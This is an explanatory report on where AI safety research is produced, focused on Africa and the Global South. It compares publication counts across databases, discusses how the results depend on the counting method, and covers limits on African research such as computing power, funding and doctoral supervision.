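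For countries outside the top ten, the Almanac again gives only an upper limit, which is 2.2% for all AI articles. African and Latin American countries are missing from the AI lists too, so their absence is not unique to safety research. Conferences show a similar pattern. *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025* (Sallan, 2026) maps authorship by country for 504 of that conference's papers, about one in seven of those accepted, and finds Africa and South America largely missing.

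Because of the limits, the top-ten lists don't show these countries' safety intensity. The lists would be the same whether Kenya or Brazil, for example, had a higher safety intensity than the United States or almost no safety research.

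## How much AI safety research comes from Africa and the rest of the Global South?

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI safety papers from Africa, or from the Global South as a whole. The closest evidence suggests that sub-Saharan Africa produces about 1% of all AI research, and that the Global South outside China, India and Singapore produces a few per cent of AI safety research.

### Counts of safety papers

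ETO's *AI safety*, the Research Almanac's page on the field, gives only an upper limit for each African country, but ETO has figures for countries outside the top ten. ETO directs readers who want national safety figures to a separate tool, the Country Activity Tracker. The files behind that tool, ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, count AI articles by country, research field and year. No published study appears to have used these resources to report how many safety articles come from South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya or Brazil.

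The closest thing to a direct count is the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), in which a Beijing research group led by Yi Zeng compared how ready 40 countries are for the risks of AI. In February 2025 the group searched DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and identified safety papers using the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1 and keywords based on the *International AI Safety Report*. The table shows the United States and the Global South countries that the group listed by name.

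| Country | AI safety papers | Share of the 40 countries' total |
|---|---|---|
| China | 9,521 | 28.8% |
| United States | 9,319 | 28.1% |
| India | 784 | 2.4% |
| Singapore | 745 | 2.3% |
| Brazil | 277 | 0.8% |
| Saudi Arabia | 217 | 0.7% |
| 20 countries grouped as "others" | 1,456 | 4.4% |

South Africa is the only African country among the 40. It is one of the 20 countries grouped in the last row, which average 73 papers each. If the researchers named every larger producer separately, as their chart suggests, South Africa has fewer papers than Israel (213) or Portugal (194). Egypt, Nigeria and Kenya are not in the index.

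These figures don't match the Almanac's. China is slightly ahead of the United States in the index, but in the Almanac it has only 57% as many safety articles as the United States. The index has one Indian paper for every 12 American ones, and the Almanac has one for every five. Different definitions probably explain part of the difference. Data privacy is one of the main topics in the index, but ETO leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. DBLP covers only computer science, so it will miss much of the policy and social research that African authors include in AI safety.

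Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have the highest safety intensity of the 40 countries, at 9.1%, 8.3% and 7.7%. All three are rich, so their results don't generalize well to Africa or Latin America.

### Regional shares of all AI research

Figures for AI research as a whole cover far more countries, but they are less direct evidence about safety. Stanford HAI breaks down English-language AI publications in computer science by World Bank region. In the table below, the third column excludes publications with no known country, and the population shares are rounded estimates.

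| Region | Share of AI publications, 2024 | Share of those with a known country | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia and Pacific | 26.42% | 42.2% | 29% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 13.52% | 21.6% | 11% |
| South Asia | 8.25% | 13.2% | 24% |
| North America | 8.18% | 13.1% | 5% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 4.27% | 6.8% | 6% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.21% | 1.9% | 8% |
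| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.83% | 1.3% | 16% |
| Unknown | 37.33% | – | – |

The publication shares are for 2024 alone. Stanford HAI's chart runs from 2013 to 2024, but the percentages label the ends of its lines, which show the final year. *Glaring Expertise Gap* (Sakwa, 2026), an article on the Kenyan technology site Techweez, misreports 0.83% as sub-Saharan Africa's share of all AI publications between 2013 and 2024, though it correctly gives 26.42%, from the same chart, as the 2024 figure for East Asia and the Pacific.

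Sub-Saharan Africa's share of AI publications is about a twentieth of its share of the world's population, or about a twelfth if publications with no known country are left out. North America produces roughly 30 times as many AI publications per person as sub-Saharan Africa. Latin America's share of publications is also far below its share of the population. South Asia publishes about as much as North America but has almost five times as many people.

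Stanford HAI gives no total for Africa because it uses the World Bank's regions, which group Egypt, Morocco, Algeria and their neighbours with the Middle East. Africa's share of AI publications in 2024 must lie between 0.83% and 5.1%. It is probably well below 5.1%, since that figure includes large Middle Eastern producers such as Saudi Arabia.

Population is a crude benchmark, because some countries have many more researchers per person than others. *The state of artificial intelligence research in South Africa* (2025) instead uses an activity index, which adjusts for a country's total scientific output and the world's activity in AI. South Africa published more than 1,000 AI papers in 2022, but it still produced less than its proportional share according to the index, so the small size of its research system does not fully explain its low AI output.

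### Differences within Africa

The *Talent Landscape Mapping & Pathways Report* by GSMA, the trade association for mobile phone operators, counts more than 5,300 African AI publications in 2025, the highest annual total in its data. Most come from Nigeria, Morocco, Ghana, South Africa and Algeria, and North and West Africa together account for about 59%.

*Mapping AI-Health Research in Africa* (2025) found that African researchers contributed to 2.8% of the world's publications on AI in health between 2020 and 2025. Egypt and South Africa were well ahead of other African countries. Egypt isn't among GSMA's five leaders, although the two sources cover different subjects and years. The African health papers attracted 2.34 times as many citations as the world average for comparable work, which the study links to international collaboration. International partners contributed to 62.5% of the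 papers, particularly partners in Saudi Arabia, India, the United States, China and the United Kingdom.

Countries that produce a lot of AI research are not always active in AI safety. Segun and colleagues found meaningful national activity on safety only in Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa. Nigeria and Egypt are missing from that list, while Rwanda is on it even though neither of the other sources places it among the leading AI producers. Segun and colleagues assessed national efforts, though, so other countries could still have individual researchers who publish on safety.

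Nobody appears to have measured what share of Africa's AI research is about safety. Among the ten countries with the most AI articles in ETO's Almanac, that share ranges from 1.2% in India to 4.5% in the United States. If Africa's share were within that range, between about 65 and 240 of the 5,300 African AI publications GSMA counted would be about safety. American institutions averaged almost 2,000 safety articles a year between 2019 and 2024. The African estimate only illustrates the likely scale, since GSMA and ETO may define AI research differently and Africa's share could be outside the range.

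### Research on bias and fairness

There is more detailed evidence on where authors work in bias research than in most other parts of AI safety. Shrestha and colleagues analysed 692 papers and counted first authors separately, to distinguish leading a project from taking part in one. The first author was in the United States for 337 papers (48.7%), China for 51, the United Kingdom for 47 and Germany for 39.

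India contributed more than any other country in the under-represented regions, which these researchers say include South Asia, Africa and Latin America. Authors in India led 20 papers (2.9% of the total), two more than authors in Italy. Altogether, 64 authors worked in India and 1,145 in the United States. No Indian institution ranks among the leading contributors, which suggests that the country's output is spread across many institutions.

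Shrestha and colleagues measured how unevenly first-authored papers were spread across 52 countries using the Gini coefficient, which economists often use for income. It is calculated by comparing each country's number of papers with that of every country, including itself, and dividing the average difference by twice the average number of papers per country. The coefficient is 0 if all countries have the same number of papers and approaches 1 if a single country has them all. For example, it is 0 for four countries with 5 papers each, and 0.575 for four countries with 1, 1, 2 and 16 papers.

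The coefficient for bias research was 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.79. This understates how uneven the field is worldwide because it covers only the 52 countries that contributed papers. Including the countries that contributed none would raise the coefficient to about 0.94.

The papers fall into five areas, and the United States leads in all of them:

| Area | Papers | Share with a first author in the United States |
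|---|---|---|
| General fairness | 319 | 58.3% |
| Language models | 151 | not stated |
| Health | 115 | 45.2% |
| Recommender systems | 69 | not stated |
| Graph-based methods | 38 | not stated |

Health was the most internationally balanced area, but mostly among richer countries and China. Canada led 7.0% of the health papers and the United Kingdom 6.1%. Shrestha and colleagues cite a study of fairness in health AI by Alberto and colleagues, in which 82.2% of authors were from high-income countries.

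Researchers in the Global South also rarely appear in the field's international collaborations. The most common partnership was between the United States and the United Kingdom, with 29 joint papers, followed by the United States with Canada (17), Germany (14) and China (13). India had few such links despite its large university system and technical workforce.

Shrestha and colleagues searched mainly English-language databases based in the Global North, so some of the gap reflects what those databases cover. They expect that a wider search might change the size of the gap but would be unlikely to reverse it.

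An earlier review suggests that the Global South's share of fairness research has grown. In *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Lenders and Oloo (2024) examined 1,570 computer science and law papers and classified each first author's country as Global North or Global South. They used UN Trade and Development's definition, which counts China as South. In earlier years, only about 5% of papers had a first author in the Global South. They report "an almost 20% uptick" for 2023, which most likely means the share reached almost 20% that year.

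The review also recorded which places the papers were about, based on their titles and abstracts. Of the 1,570 papers, 82 focused on the United States and 60 on Europe, compared with nine on China and seven on India. Three dealt with Africa in general and one with Nigeria. Many papers named no place, and the review excluded work in languages other than English.

### Contributors to two international reports

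The contributor lists of two recent documents give some indication of who takes part in international work on AI safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) led the work on *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chaired the report and sat on the steering committee of the consensus.

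The table assigns each person to the home country or region of their organisation. The figures for the Singapore Consensus are approximate and include its organisers and secretariat. Those for the *International AI Safety Report* cover its 33 writers but not its chair, Bengio.

| Affiliation | *International AI Safety Report* writers | Singapore Consensus contributors |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 13 | 32 |
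| Europe | 16 | 14 |
| China | 1 | 22 |
| Singapore | 0 | 30 |
| Japan and South Korea | 0 | 3 |
| India | 0 | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0 | 1 |
| Africa | 0 | none identified |
| Latin America | 0 | none identified |
| Independent or unclear | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 33 | 120 |

The only writer of the *International AI Safety Report* at an organisation in the Global South was Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. Ng also helped coordinate the writing of the Singapore Consensus.

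The report's expert advisory panel is far more international, because governments and international organisations nominated its members. The published list includes 29 countries, but not the United States. Fourteen of the 29 are in the Global South if Türkiye counts as part of Asia, and three of those are African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda).

The panel gave technical feedback, while the writing team and the chair had full discretion over the content. Counting panel members together with the writers would therefore exaggerate how much of the writing came from the Global South.

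The report also had 24 senior advisers, who reviewed a draft. Two were at Tsinghua University in Beijing, one at a Brazilian university, one at a Chilean university and none at an African institution. Several African organisations did review the report, including the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Kenyan company Qhala.

The Singapore Consensus had many more contributors from Asia, partly because Singapore organised the meeting it came out of. Ten of the 30 people from Singapore worked for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency that provided much of the secretariat. China's 22 contributors came from a wider range of organisations, including universities, state research bodies and companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

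Neither list is a representative sample of the field, because organisers chose or invited most of the people on them, and many contributors work in policy or administration. An African researcher could publish regularly on AI safety without appearing on either list.

### The Global South with and without China

The Almanac's figures for the Global South, like most of the other measures, fall sharply when China is excluded. The table uses the UN agency's definition, then removes China and Singapore in turn, keeping the total the same.

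| Measure | Global South including China | Without China | Without China or Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers in the *Global Index for AI Safety* | 35–39% | 6–11% | 4–8% |
| First-authored papers on AI bias | at least 10% | at least 3% | at least 3% |
| Singapore Consensus contributors | about 46% | about 28% | about 3% |
| *International AI Safety Report* writers | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Countries that nominated panel members | 48% | 45% | 41% |

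The first row gives ranges because the index groups 20 countries together. The lower figures include none of those countries' papers as Global South research, and the higher figures include all of them. The index covers only 40 countries, so it leaves out most of Africa and much of Asia and Latin America. The minimums for bias research include only China and India, the two Global South countries for which Shrestha and colleagues report the number of first-authored papers.

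China has little effect on the panel figures because each country, whether China or Rwanda, counts once, however much research it produces.

The Global South's share of AI research in general also depends heavily on whether China is counted, according to Stanford HAI's figures. South Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa together had 14.6% of AI publications in 2024. Adding China's 17.8% brings the total to about 32%. Both totals only approximate the Global South's share, because they include Israel but leave out Indonesia, Malaysia and other developing countries in East Asia and the Pacific.

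India produces 7.6% of all AI publications, about half of the four regions' 14.6%. Without India, their share is about 7%, mostly from the Middle East and North Africa.

A rising Global South share may therefore have little to do with Africa. Lenders and Oloo do not separate China from the rest of the Global South, so Chinese papers could account for much of the increase they found in fairness research.

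## How far do the results depend on the data and the method of counting?

The exact percentages depend heavily on the data and the method of counting. Across three editions of the Research Almanac, the American share of top-cited AI safety articles fell from 58% to 30%, and growth in other countries cannot explain the whole fall. The absence of African countries from the top of the rankings depends much less on how researchers count.

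### Three editions of the same source

The table compares three editions, covering 2017 to 2022, 2018 to 2023, and 2019 to 2024. The article counts for the first two are estimates based on rounded totals and shares.

| Period | All safety articles | US articles | US share | Chinese articles | China's share | US share of top-cited | China's share of top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | about 12,000 | 40% | about 3,600 | 12% | 58% | 20% |
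| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 13,500 | 30% | about 5,400 | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 11,829 | 21% | 6,772 | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The share that the United States lost went to countries other than China or to articles with no recorded country. China's share of all safety articles stayed at 12%, and its share of top-cited ones fell.

The American count also fell by about 1,700 articles between the last two editions, when it should have risen. The newer edition covers 2024 instead of 2018, and the other years are the same. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. If growth was steady from 2018, American institutions published about 1,400 safety articles in 2018 and 2,500 in 2024, so the change of years should have added about 1,100 articles and brought the American total to about 14,600.

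With 14,600 of the 56,000 articles, the United States would have had a share of 26%. On this rough estimate, about four points of the nine-point fall from 30% to 21% come from growth elsewhere, and the other five from a change in the data or the classifier.

ETO changed the data in October 2025, according to its change log, and the latest edition builds on that update. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new system for matching authors to organisations and countries, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected errors in others. ETO warned that some publication counts fell as a result. It also stopped using Web of Science, a commercial database, and so lost about 7% of its publications, fairly evenly across regions and fields.

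The corrections seem to have affected the United States more than China. Projected back to 2018–2023, the latest data implies about 10,700 American articles, 21% fewer than the previous edition reported. The same calculation gives about 5,000 Chinese articles, 8% fewer than before. Losing Web of Science could account for most of the Chinese reduction but only about a third of the American one. The older data may have wrongly credited some articles to American organisations, but ETO has not published the breakdown by country needed to confirm this.

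ETO revised its classification of research fields at the same time, but this probably had little effect because a separate classifier identifies safety articles.

The earlier fall, from 40% to 30%, is harder to explain. The American count rose by about 1,500 while the total rose by 15,000, so growth elsewhere could in principle account for it. ETO described the change in top-cited articles as a drop of "a couple percentage points" relative to European authors and cautioned that it might not be meaningful. But the published American share had fallen by 14 points, which is too much to dismiss as noise.

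The three editions therefore do not form a reliable time series. The latest has the best affiliation data, and growth rates calculated within it are a safer guide to trends than comparisons with older editions.

### Articles with no recorded country

OpenAlex, one of the Almanac's main sources, often doesn't record where authors work. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026), a study of Russian and Ukrainian researchers, checked OpenAlex's records across all subjects. OpenAlex listed no country for any author in 53% of works from 2019, 35% from 2022 and 42% from 2023.

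Most institutions in OpenAlex's register have a country. When a paper lacks one, it is usually because software cannot match the text on the paper to an entry in the register. Large, established organisations have fairly standard names and are easier to match, so papers from small or new ones are more likely to lack a country. ETO's matching system should do better than these raw figures suggest, but ETO still has no country for 28% of the distinct organisations in its corpus.

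Records of African journals can be uneven. In *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex*, Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck (2024) compared three databases' records of journals based in Africa between 1996 and 2022.

| | OpenAlex | Scopus | Web of Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 1,055,096 | 392,625 | 357,879 |
| With an identified institution | 49% | 95% | 86% |
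| With an abstract | 72% | 90% | 87% |
| With references | 45% | 89% | 95% |

OpenAlex covers far more African publications than Scopus, a selective commercial database, but its records are much less complete. Among publications with a digital identifier, OpenAlex lists an institution for 82% of those that Scopus or Web of Science also covers, but for only 37% of the rest. A country count based on OpenAlex could therefore miss more than half of the publications that neither Scopus nor Web of Science covers.

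ETO's classifier uses titles and abstracts, so it has less information when an abstract is missing. When an article's references are missing, the papers it cites have lower citation counts. If authors in African journals cite African research more often than other authors do, these missing references make African papers less likely to be classed as top-cited.

These figures describe journals based in Africa, not African authors, who also publish in international journals and at conferences that are better recorded. Even correcting for the worst rate would not put a typical African country in the top ten. A country with 200 recorded safety articles would need 931 to match Japan, in tenth place, so the Almanac would have to be missing almost four fifths of that country's articles.

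Missing records are a greater threat to the comparison between the United States and China. *Beyond openness* (2025) examined about 1.5 million Chinese journal articles in OpenAlex and found a linked institution for only 44%. If the Almanac identified the country for 44% of Chinese safety articles and 95% of American ones, the corrected totals would be about 15,400 for China and 12,500 for the United States. The real difference in identification rates is probably much smaller, because the Almanac covers research with an English title or abstract and ETO does its own matching. Still, unequal records could explain part of the American lead.

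Affiliation data has recently become less complete for major publishers too. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, analysed 13.5 million articles from 25 publishers' journals. In OpenAlex's September 2025 data, 95% of articles from 2023 had an identified institution, compared with 61% of those from 2025. The decline began with articles from 2024, the last year the Almanac covers.

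Jahn suspects that missing information from publishers and technical faults at OpenAlex both contributed. OpenAlex has since restored institution links for about 20 million works, according to its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026). It is unclear how much of the problem remained when ETO compiled its latest figures, or which countries it affected most.

### Language and coverage

The Almanac's English-only rule lowers the totals of countries whose researchers publish entirely in other languages. The effect is probably larger for Senegal, Mozambique or Brazil than for Nigeria, Kenya or India, where most academic publishing is in English.

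The count also misses articles from China because ETO can no longer access many journals based there, which earlier versions of its corpus covered better. China's current total is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### Classifier errors

In testing, 27% of the articles the classifier flagged were not about safety, and it missed 20% of the safety articles. If these error rates held for the whole corpus, about 15,000 of the 56,000 articles in the Almanac would not belong there, and about 10,000 safety articles would be missing. The two errors partly cancel out, so the true total would be about 51,000.

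The rates may not hold for the whole corpus. ETO tested the classifier on a set that deliberately included articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, whereas only about 3% of AI articles in the corpus are about safety.

Errors that affect all countries equally do not change the ranking. For the American lead over China to disappear, the classifier would have to be right about only half of the American articles it flagged but 87% of the Chinese ones, assuming that it missed the same proportion in both countries. Such a large difference in accuracy is unlikely.

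For African research, the choice of words may matter more. Most of the classifier's labelling rules rely on keywords and similar clues, and ETO's *How we define AI safety* says that staff kept only rules that were right at least 74% of the time. A paper about harm from a faulty medical chatbot could be harder to detect if it doesn't use the field's usual terms. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens more often with African papers.

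### Joint papers, emigration and recent work

Full counting probably makes Africa's contribution look larger than fractional counting would. Foreign partners contributed to more than 60% of African papers on AI in health, so the difference could be large if safety research is similar.

Anyone could check this with ETO's free labels, updated monthly, which mark the works in OpenAlex that are AI safety research. They could combine the labels with OpenAlex's affiliation data to divide credit between countries, or to count safety articles from every African country. Nobody appears to have published such a recount, which would still have the same gaps in affiliation data.

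Counting by workplace has the opposite effect, because it leaves out Africans who have moved abroad. *Frontlines and faultlines* measured such losses by following researchers who had published from Russian or Ukrainian institutions. It counted them as having left only when all of their papers in a given year listed foreign institutions. Applied to Africa, this method would find researchers who published there before leaving but miss those who left as students.

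Recent papers also make the top-cited lists less certain. A paper from late 2024 has had little time to collect citations, so a few can determine whether it makes the top 10% for its year. Early citations may also favour well-known authors and institutions. ETO warns that data from the most recent two years may be substantially incomplete.

### Reports and forum posts

Some AI safety research never appears in a journal or at a conference. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. It identified 2,328 safety papers, of which only nine were on control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they try to. The researchers caution that preprints, reports and blog posts make up a large part of safety work.

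The Almanac includes preprints but not forum posts. Leaving out forum posts probably lowers the American and British totals more than China's, since China has few of the independent safety organisations that often publish on forums. African policy reports could also be missing from the count, although ETO's definition would exclude many of them anyway.

### A different database and definition

*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) searched Scopus for publications from 1995 to June 2025 with the phrase "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. It analysed 608 publications, more than half of them from 2024 and 2025.

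| Country | Publications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 227 | 37.3% |
| United Kingdom | 115 | 18.9% |
| Germany | 55 | 9.0% |
| China | 49 | 8.1% |
| Australia | 30 | 4.9% |
| Canada | 28 | 4.6% |
| India | 27 | 4.4% |
| Netherlands | 22 | 3.6% |
| Spain | 22 | 3.6% |
| France | 18 | 3.0% |

The United States still ranks first, and eight of the ten countries are also among the Almanac's ten largest producers. The Netherlands and Spain replace Italy and Japan. China falls from second to fourth, behind the United Kingdom and Germany.

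The search method probably explains much of China's fall. It finds only papers that use the field's own label, which is common in the British and American research community. ETO's classifier can also count papers that never use the label.

The sample is also small enough for individual authors to affect the results. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wrote 25 of the publications, or 11% of the American total. Azmi and colleagues describe the 608 publications as the "most cited" but do not say whether the search found others.

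Azmi and colleagues put Africa's share at about 2% and Latin America's at about 1%, or roughly 12 and 6 publications. They don't list the countries or papers behind these estimates, so the figures are only a rough guide. No African country is among their 20 largest producers. Finland is 20th with seven publications, so no African country can have more than seven.

China's position varies most between sources. The table shows the number of Chinese papers for every American one in each count.

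| Count | Chinese papers per American paper |
|---|---|
| AI bias research, Shrestha and colleagues | 0.15 |
| "AI safety" or "safe AI" in Scopus, Azmi and colleagues | 0.22 |
| Responsible AI at six conferences in 2024, Stanford HAI | 0.41 |
| AI safety from 2019 to 2024, ETO | 0.57 |
| AI safety in the *Global Index for AI Safety* | 1.02 |
| Responsible AI at six conferences in 2025, Stanford HAI | 2.06 |

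Differences in definition, database and period all contribute to this range, so saying that one country leads the other means little without specifying all three.

### From robust to fragile

The main findings are listed here from the most robust to the most fragile:

1. No African country is a leading producer of AI safety research. None ranks near the top in any of the counts, under broad or narrow definitions, and missing records would have to be extreme to change that.
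2. The United States is one of the two largest producers. It ranks first or second in every count, although missing affiliations make its exact lead uncertain.
3. The United States leads in widely cited safety research. It does so in all three editions of the Almanac, but its lead over China shrank from 2.9 times as many top-cited articles to 1.8 times. No other source has measured this for the field as a whole.
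4. The United States produces more safety articles than China. This is true in most of the counts, but not in the *Global Index for AI Safety* or among the 2025 conference papers.
5. The order of the countries below the top two is uncertain. Germany leads the United Kingdom by only 117 articles in the Almanac, and the United Kingdom has twice as many as Germany in the Scopus study.
6. The exact shares are the least reliable. One revision of ETO's data appears to have lowered the American share of safety articles by about five points, which is more than the whole share of any country except the United States and China.

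## What limits AI research of every kind in Africa and other poorer regions?

African researchers generally have less computing power, less public funding and fewer experienced supervisors than researchers in rich countries, and many people who train in AI move abroad. Each of these problems probably reduces how much AI research Africa produces, but most of the evidence is descriptive and does not show how many more papers researchers would write if one of the problems went away.

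A low volume of research cannot fully explain why poorer regions have few top-cited AI articles, because India publishes a great deal of AI research and still has few of them.

### Computing power

Most AI experiments run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Without them, a researcher can still work on theory or policy, but training a large model or examining one closely is impractical.

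A few countries have most of the world's AI hardware. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) measures the capacity of AI data centres by the electricity they can draw. In 2024 the United States had 67% of the world's capacity and the ten largest national markets had 93%, while all other countries together had less than one gigawatt. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found AI chips in 132 of the 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres) they counted. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had the hardware to train models.

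Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026). The table combines that paper's figures for African countries with Stanford HAI's figures for other countries. The two sources use different listings, so small differences mean little.

| Country | Data centres of all kinds |
|---|---|
| United States | 5,427 |
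| Germany | 529 |
| United Kingdom | 523 |
| China | 449 |
| India | 153 |
| South Africa | 64 |
| Nigeria | 28 |
| Kenya | 19 |
| Morocco | 14 |
| Egypt | 13 |

The number of data centres in a country is a poor predictor of its research output. China has fewer than Germany or the United Kingdom but publishes six or seven times as many AI articles as either. The count doesn't reflect the size of each centre, and researchers can also rent computing power in another country. For an individual researcher, the price of computing power may matter more than its location.

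The most widely quoted figure on access is that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the computing power it needs. It comes from *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), an analysis of 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network for people who work with AI. About 1% had GPUs on their own premises, and another 4% could pay for GPUs in the cloud, mostly up to about $1,000 a month. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or the free version of Google Colab, an online service that limits how much its users can run.

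Other writers have since overstated how broadly the 5% figure applies. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026) describes it as a United Nations finding about African AI researchers. The figure comes from a guest post on a UN agency's website, whose authors run Zindi and a group that campaigns for investment in African computing, and the sample was not limited to researchers. It is useful evidence about Zindi's members, but university researchers could have better or worse access.

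Academic researchers elsewhere often have modest computing resources too. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% of respondents had no cloud budget. The important difference may be between having a few GPUs and having none.

### What a modest experiment costs

Four GPUs are enough for a lot of publishable work. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other systems build on. Papers that reported their hardware used a median of four GPUs. In a survey of first authors, the median project took 123 days.

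Four top-end GPUs cost $80,000 to $120,000 at the late-2024 prices in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), not counting the rest of the machine. That is many times the average annual income almost anywhere in Africa.

Renting GPUs is cheaper. At an assumed $2 an hour each, running four non-stop for a month would cost about $5,800. Many paying Zindi users could afford $1,000 a month, or $4,000 over a four-month project, which would rent four GPUs for about three weeks. A careful researcher could complete a small study in that time, but not repeat many failed experiments.

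Tsado and Lee's own prices are much higher. They estimate that $1,000 a month buys about two hours a day on an A100, an older high-end GPU. That is nearly $17 an hour. Other figures in their article work out at about $33 an hour. They may have priced machines with several GPUs. At $17 an hour, the same $4,000 would pay for only two and a half days on four GPUs.

Exchange rates can also make computing more expensive, because cloud companies often charge in US dollars. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists currency swings among the extra costs for African users. If a university awards a grant in local currency and that currency loses 20% of its value against the dollar, the grant buys 20% less computing time.

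Local hardware avoids some of these problems but needs reliable electricity. Agbeyangi and Lukose report daily blackouts in much of West and Central Africa. A power cut can stop a training run and destroy any work since the last saved copy.

### Is hardware the main constraint?

New data centres do not automatically lead to more research. In *Africa's AI moment*, Tsado and Miller (2025) report that many African data centre operators have under-used equipment, even though researchers and companies say they cannot get enough computing time. Tsado and Miller attribute this mismatch to causes including high GPU prices, uncertain demand and a shortage of skills.

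Their figures support the idea that price and access matter more than the number of chips. They estimate unmet demand for training models at 7 million GPU-hours over three years, which about 270 GPUs running continuously could supply. Cassava Technologies, an African company, plans to install 12,000 GPUs with Nvidia, about 45 times as many, but many researchers might still be unable to afford to use them.

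A shortage of computing power clearly prevents some experiments. Its effect on the total number of papers is harder to measure, because studies such as Hao and colleagues' mostly examine published work and leave out people who abandoned a project, or never started one, for lack of GPUs. Researchers can also choose topics that need less hardware. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that papers on subjects such as grammar and sentiment analysis generally used less powerful equipment than papers on AI agents or code.

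### Research funding

Funding pays for salaries, students, equipment and travel, so a lack of it makes most of the other problems worse. Agbeyangi and Lukose write that African governments generally put little of their national budgets into AI, but mention a South African government research challenge as an exception.

That leaves a large gap, because governments fund much of the AI research at leading conferences. Hao and colleagues found that, among the foundation model papers that stated their type of funder, about 85% had government funding, 29% had corporate funding and 10% had money from foundations, with some having more than one. These percentages are rough because only about 15% of all the papers gave this information.

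Hao and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a country's income per person and its number of funded papers, and concluded that policy and institutions matter more than wealth. The total size of an economy could also matter. China is much poorer per person than the United States, but its government has far more money to spend than that of a small rich country.

Private investment does not fill the gap. African AI start-ups received $14 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 0.03% of the world's venture capital for AI companies, according to Okolo. *The Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Moore and Tieru, 2026) traced over $2 billion of AI investment by larger companies between 2019 and 2025, concentrated in South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria. Foreign companies secured undersea cables and data centres years before they began training large numbers of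 workers. Little of this spending is likely to pay for doctoral students or university laboratories.

African researchers therefore rely heavily on foreign funders. The University of Cape Town (2026) is setting up what it describes as the largest GPU cluster for AI research at any African university, under a £58 million programme funded by Britain and Canada. The Canadian funder IDRC's project page, *Africa Compute Initiative*, lists a budget of 8.4 million Canadian dollars over three years. The project is still at an early stage and held its first workshop in May 2026 (Thwani, 2026, *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure*).

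Foreign grants make research possible that might otherwise not happen, but they also make it depend heavily on decisions in other countries. Okolo notes that the United States supported many digital projects in Africa before it dismantled its aid agency, USAID. A three-year grant can pay for a computer cluster without guaranteeing a salary for the person who maintains it in the fourth year. Funders can also influence who works together. Agbeyangi and Lukose report that African researchers are more likely to write papers with colleagues in Europe or Asia, where the funding comes from, than with those in neighbouring countries.

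Some African researchers want more of the funding to come from within the continent. In *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape* (Nigatu, 2026), an organiser describes a workshop at the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual African machine learning conference. Participants discussed how government investment had contributed to the growth of AI in China and India. Some wanted African businesses to replace Western funders, while others warned against copying Asian projects that had harmed communities or the environment.

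This evidence does not show how much additional funding would increase research output. Countries that spend more on research usually also have stronger universities and more trained researchers, so simply comparing countries cannot isolate the effect of money. The American aid cuts could offer a better test if researchers who lost funding can be compared with similar colleagues who kept theirs.

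### Doctoral training and supervision

Doctoral students usually learn to do research from a supervisor who already publishes. A country with few AI professors can therefore train only a few new researchers, which leaves it short of professors later. For example, a country with ten AI professors who each train one doctoral graduate every two years gains five graduates a year. If three of those graduates move abroad and one joins a company, only one remains to supervise others.

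Agbeyangi and Lukose write that few AI professors remain in Africa, although some universities offer specialised AI degrees and many leading universities in Nigeria and South Africa have postgraduate programmes. They do not give the number of professors or doctoral graduates.

Okolo cites estimates of Africa's AI workforce that range from 5,000 to 62,000 professionals, probably because they use different definitions. Neither figure shows how many of these people can supervise a doctorate.

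Students face practical barriers before they reach that stage. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025) reports a survey in which more than a third of respondents said unreliable or expensive internet made it harder to use AI learning materials or take online courses. When asked what would improve AI education, 69% chose better computing and laboratory facilities and 68% chose scholarships or other financial help. These answers reflect respondents' opinions and don't establish which change would produce the most researchers.

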